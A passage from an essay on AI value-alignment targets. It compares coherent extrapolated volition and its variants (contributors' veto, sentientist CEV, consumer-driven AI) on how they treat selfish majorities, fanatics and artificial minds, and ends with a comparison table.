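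### An initial push towards altruism

Yudkowsky's rule against steering the outcome held even for a selfish majority. If plain extrapolation would have reached a kinder humanity after all, he asked, wouldn't the programmers be ashamed to have ruined it because they didn't trust other people? After switching the AI off, though, they could start again from somewhere else. He suggested four starting points, which would use up some of the few tries he allowed before he would call it gerrymandering:

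- an idealized generic human
- the same human "with an initial push toward altruism"
- the same human with a push towards "transpersonal philosophy", which presumably means concern for more than oneself
- an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse people, all of them exceptionally nice

Using a generic human might achieve nothing, because if 80% of people are selfish, a generic human is probably selfish too. The push towards altruism is plainly imposed motivational idealization, since the programmers add a motive that most people don't have and may not want. The push towards philosophy seems to be the same, unless it only gives the person new arguments to consider. Nobody's motives change in the imaginary civilization, but the programmers determine its motives by choosing who lives there.

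The push is only *initial*, because the AI then extrapolates the altruistic human as it would anyone else. Suppose the generic human starts with Cal's weight of 0.01 and the programmers raise it to 0.1. The weight stays at 0.1 only if the more generous person is content to remain generous. If they come to feel exploited and wish their weight were 0.01 again, an AI that makes people more like who they wish they were will return it to 0.01. Cal is also content at 0.01, so the programmers would be choosing between two people who each approve of themselves.

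### A veto for the people who built it

Arbital's remedy begins without changing anyone's motives. Arbital explains why the usual reasons for counting everyone equally fail in the selfish-bastards case. Being fair to the 90% would harm their artificial victims. The builders wouldn't betray supporters by refusing to count the 90% equally, because by assumption the 90% neither supported the project nor had to permit it. Counting them equally wouldn't be deferring to better judgment either, because the builders would still reject the result if they were fully informed.

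However, builders who simply took over, or who studied the result and corrected it, would face the temptation that CEV was meant to remove. Arbital therefore proposes a procedure with stages:

1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes would have it do. If anyone's extrapolated self worries about the coming check, the AI deletes that worry, so that the check can't influence the result.
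2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They vote yes or no on the whole plan and can't amend it. The AI also removes any thought that they might get a better deal by refusing, so they judge only whether the plan is too horrible to allow.
3. If they vote yes, the AI carries out the plan.
4. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would not bother to consult other people's wishes or care about their welfare.
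5. The contributors vote on this fallback. The AI runs it if they approve, and otherwise shuts down safely so that people can think again.

Step 4 makes the main change to people's motives. This change is imposed motivational idealization, because the AI removes people's disregard for others whether or not they would want to lose it. The first two steps also delete some concerns, but only strategic ones. The contributors' vote changes nobody's motives, though it gives the contributors' motives a power that nobody else's have. If a weighted majority of contributors would enjoy owning minds, they will approve the first plan and the AI will never reach the fallback.

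Step 4 removes motives and adds none, so it leaves people less altruistic than Yudkowsky's push would. It would probably leave Cal unchanged, because he cares a little about strangers and, with unchecked power, could often help them while giving up almost nothing. So the fallback could still include many people who would keep their money.

A more serious difficulty is deciding who counts as "others". If the word covers only humans, someone who respects every human but tortures artificial minds passes the test, so the fallback doesn't address the case that prompted it. If it also covers artificial minds, the designers have already decided that these minds matter, which is what they and the 90% disagreed about.

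Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice. Suppose Alice, who was not involved in the project, complains that the AI has discarded the part of her that would have ignored everyone else if it had the power. The builders can reply that if acting unilaterally is acceptable, they may unilaterally leave that part out. This is a good answer to someone who claims a right to do as she likes, but it works less well against someone who would abuse power without ever having claimed that doing so is right, and most selfish people are probably more like that.

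### When one per cent want everyone else to suffer

A selfish majority is dangerous because it doesn't care what happens to others, but a much smaller group can do more damage if it strongly wants others to suffer. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment.

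The trouble comes from the random draw behind Arbital's parliament of delegates. The AI never makes the draw, but the delegates must bargain as if it would follow a failure to agree. Without this rule, even a bare majority that held together could do anything it wanted to everyone else.

Let *p* be the share of fanatics, and suppose that the hell they want is *k* times as bad for everyone else as heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, then failing to agree is worth

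(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *k*

to each of the others. With *p* at 1% and *k* at 100, this is the −0.01 that would lead the 99% to concede everything.

The outcome gets worse if the AI can invent a worse hell. At *k* = 1,000, failure is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the heretics would agree to a guaranteed punishment nine times as bad as heaven is good. The fanatics would agree too, if they preferred that guarantee to a 1% chance of the full punishment. Having fewer fanatics doesn't necessarily help much. With one fanatic in a million and a *k* of 10 million, failure is still worth about −9. Cederborg's example of a "lesser" punishment is to create 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that that heretic cares about them as much as possible, and to torture them all for 10¹⁵ years.

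Knowledge would help only if the fanatics' hatred rested on a mistake, for instance about what God wants, and Cederborg assumes it doesn't. Designers could remove the hatred, which would be imposed motivational idealization. Cederborg instead suggests leaving the fanatics as they are and refusing to serve some of their wishes. A wish about another person would count only if it showed concern for that person's well-being or that person approved of counting it.

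This rule resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, but it gives the possible victim a say. The AI would ignore the fanatics' wish for hell, so they couldn't use it as a threat in bargaining. Someone would still have to decide what counts as concern, since an inquisitor may torture a heretic in the sincere belief that it will save the heretic's soul. The rule also does nothing about ordinary selfishness, because Cal's wish to keep his money isn't a wish about anyone else. And it protects only those whose wishes the AI already counts, which excludes the 1,800 artificial minds.

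Designers could instead change what happens when the delegates fail to agree. If everyone got nothing, the 99% would have no reason to accept anything worse. But Cederborg thinks the parliament is only one example of a wider problem, which this change wouldn't fix. In any AI that does what a group wants, each person has almost no control over which wishes *about that person* the AI adopts, because billions of others outvote them.

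### What customers would ask for

Developers may never build an AI that serves humanity as a whole. Companies have more reason to build AIs that serve their customers, and customers spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. Gifts and charity made up only about 3.1% of a typical US household's spending in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. On this argument, an AI that does what its user wants is much like a very large pay rise, and people who are many times richer than their ancestors still don't give most of their money away. Few customers would pay for an AI that worked for all sentient life, just as few employers would hire someone who planned to work for other people.

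This need not be a disaster for humans. If everyone is rich and spends the money on themselves, that could be about as good as everyone spending it on each other. The danger is to anyone who isn't a customer. Many people admit they dislike causing animals to suffer but eat meat anyway because they enjoy it. If AIs that could suffer turned out to be more productive or cheaper to train, customers would face the same choice and might make it the same way.

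One reply is that selfish wants run out as people get richer, though today's billionaires give little sign of it.

Deliberate altruism might also matter out of proportion to its share of spending. Suppose people spend 97% of their wealth on themselves and 3% on helping others, and each altruistic dollar does 100 times as much good as each selfish dollar accidentally does harm. The good then outweighs the harm by 300 to 97. These numbers are invented, but people trying to help others should usually do more good per dollar than consumers do harm by accident.

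People might even pay for AIs that restrain them. Someone who keeps skipping the gym could buy an AI that tricks them into going, and a society could agree to build AIs that limit its short-sightedness for its grandchildren's sake. These AIs would serve informed or self-endorsed wishes, and people could buy them for themselves.

The argument from consumer spending is about what people will actually ask for, so it can't show that they would stay selfish if fully informed. It does suggest that companies have a commercial reason to choose people's actual wishes as the target, and under that target Ann, Ben and Cal all keep their money. Evidence that learning facts changes people's generosity only modestly makes it harder to assume that better-informed customers would change this outcome.

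### Is everyone else a paperclipper?

The contributors' veto rests on the assumption that the people who build the AI can at least trust each other's extrapolated wishes. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) questions that assumption. The "atheism" in the title refers to distrust of anyone else who might steer the future.

Many arguments about the danger of AI depend on the idea that value is fragile. On this view, an AI with a slightly wrong goal might behave well in familiar situations but would produce something worthless if it gained enough power to rearrange the galaxy. The standard example is a paperclipper, an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Two different goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary cases and different ones in extreme cases. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander, in which several train lines share a track as far as West Oakland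 and then diverge. A utilitarian and a religious believer both think we should give to charity and not rob the poor, but with unlimited power, one might fill the universe with blissful rats and the other with people singing hymns in cubes of semiprecious stone.

Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to people as well as machines. Two people who both want to maximize pleasure might have slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each might find the other's ideal universe close to worthless. Selfishness produces the same result more simply, because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Carlsmith calls it a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis" that people would all converge on similar values after enough reflection.

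Someone who followed the argument to its conclusion would trust only themselves, and perhaps not even themselves after falling in love or reading a book, since either could change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and thinks plenty of people would bring about outcomes far better than a world of paperclips.

Soares, in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), is much more optimistic. Soares guesses that extrapolating Soares alone would give nearly the same result as extrapolating everyone, perhaps because the extrapolated Soares would hand the decision to humanity. In the comments, a supporter of this view expects people to converge on questions such as whether slavery is wrong, but less on questions such as which ice cream is best. People could settle the second kind separately, especially in a universe with abundant resources. A critic replies that there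 is no neutral way to extrapolate people, so whoever picks the method still influences the result.

Agreement that slavery is wrong is the right thing to hope for, but it might not protect artificial minds, because the 90% could sincerely agree and still deny that the minds in their computers are slaves. One researcher's guess about how generous they would become is also weak evidence about eight billion other people.

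Carlsmith thinks much of the difficulty comes from imagining that one agent will become dictator of everything. People with different values already live together, partly because they share some norms and partly because none has unchecked power. A commenter adds that each newborn also has different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, yet a selfish person isn't obviously better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, where there are more people to trade with.

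That is reassuring about Cal, who would make a good neighbour, but much less reassuring for minds that someone else owns. Carlsmith accepts that anyone without power can expect bad treatment from powerful agents who don't care about them.

### Minds without a vote

Arbital proposes extrapolating every living human, including small children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, but not animals, the dead or intelligent life elsewhere. One reason is that humans can correct the omission. If animals deserve a say, people who knew more would presumably see that and give them one. But if programmers give animals a vote at the start, humans might not be able to take it back, and an extrapolated animal could have very strange wishes. The other reason is to keep peace between people. Living people could fight over the AI if the programmers ignored them, a risk the dead don't pose.

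A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that counting each living human equally is such an obvious stopping point. A rich person might want votes in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter adds that equal votes are an odd choice if the aim is to avoid conflict, since they take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator.

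The selfish-bastards case is a direct problem for Arbital's first reason, because the humans in it know everything and still leave the artificial minds out. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, therefore proposes *sentientist* CEV, which extrapolates the wishes of every sentient being the AI could affect. Moret compares ordinary CEV to a version that extrapolates only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Nobody would think it fair to make women depend on the chance that men, after enough reflection, would care about women as much as about themselves. Moret thinks animals and digital minds have even more reason to worry, given what humans already do to animals for the sake of taste.

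The suffering at stake could be enormous. People might spread wildlife to other planets, along with the suffering wild animals endure, or run detailed simulations that contain suffering minds. Digital minds are especially easy to harm on a large scale because copying them could take few resources, they might have no way to escape or die, and it may be hard to tell whether they are suffering.

Moret would protect future minds by having the AI act, at each moment, on the extrapolated wishes of everyone then alive. If the 90% created 1,800 minds to torment them, those minds would get a vote at once. Even if each used only 1 of its 10 units of influence, the opposition would grow from 100 units to 1,900, against the owners' 180. The owners could foresee this, so they would have little reason to create the minds.

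Under Moret's rule, existing beings also decide which new minds to create. If the AI instead aimed to satisfy whoever existed *after* it acted, it could create trillions of minds with easily satisfied wishes and ignore everyone else. The rule seems to work less well against a large majority, which could create minds that agreed with it to win more votes. The majority could also create minds that loved being owned and would still love it after learning everything. It is hard to say whether anyone has wronged such a mind, and counting its vote wouldn't settle the question.

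This remedy changes whose wishes the AI counts, which is a separate choice from how to idealize those wishes. The owners learn no new facts and stay as selfish as before. But animals' wishes are harder to idealize. To find out what a squirrel would want if it knew more, an AI would have to imagine a squirrel that could understand what it was told. Moret replies that humans also lack the abilities needed to work out their own extrapolated wishes. The squirrel would need a much bigger change, though, and it is doubtful that much of its original motivation would survive.

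Moret isn't sure that anyone should try to build sentientist CEV. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and, through some small error, fail to notice that they were suffering. Humans who objected to sharing power might also react in ways that left animals worse off. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe the related dangers that unaligned AI systems could threaten humanity and that people could mistreat AI systems that deserve moral consideration.

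### Three requests

The table compares how eight targets handle a charitable gift, a revenge killing and a rule about artificial minds. The comparison assumes that learning facts doesn't change what anyone wants for its own sake.

The gift case is the choice facing Ann, Ben and Cal, with *b* set to 20. The possible killers are Arbital's enemy of the Capulets, who would decide against killing if better informed; the version of Fred who has no principle against killing out of hatred but hopes to stop hating; and Gus, who hopes to outgrow his pity. In the rule case, 90% of informed people would still allow others to own and hurt artificial minds.

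The first four targets are based on what each person would want, considered separately, while the next three also include other people's wishes, including the victim's wish to live.

| Target | Who gives money to strangers? | Who gets help with a killing? | May people own and hurt artificial minds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual wishes | Nobody | The Capulets' enemy and Fred | Yes |
| Informed wishes | Ann | Fred | Yes |
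| Self-endorsed motives | Ann and Ben | Gus | Yes, unless enough of the 90% wish they cared more |
| Imposed motives (*w* = 0.1 and no malice) | All three | Nobody | No, if the designers extend the added concern to artificial minds |
| CEV as proposed in 2004 | Ann, and perhaps Ben | Probably nobody, unless many people hate the same victim | Yes |
| The fallback after a contributors' veto | Ann | Probably nobody | No, if "others" includes artificial minds |
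| Sentientist CEV | Ann, and perhaps Ben | Probably nobody | Probably not, because the minds would get a vote |
| Fixed standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness | Ann, once she has heard the facts | Nobody, where killing is illegal | It depends on the law |
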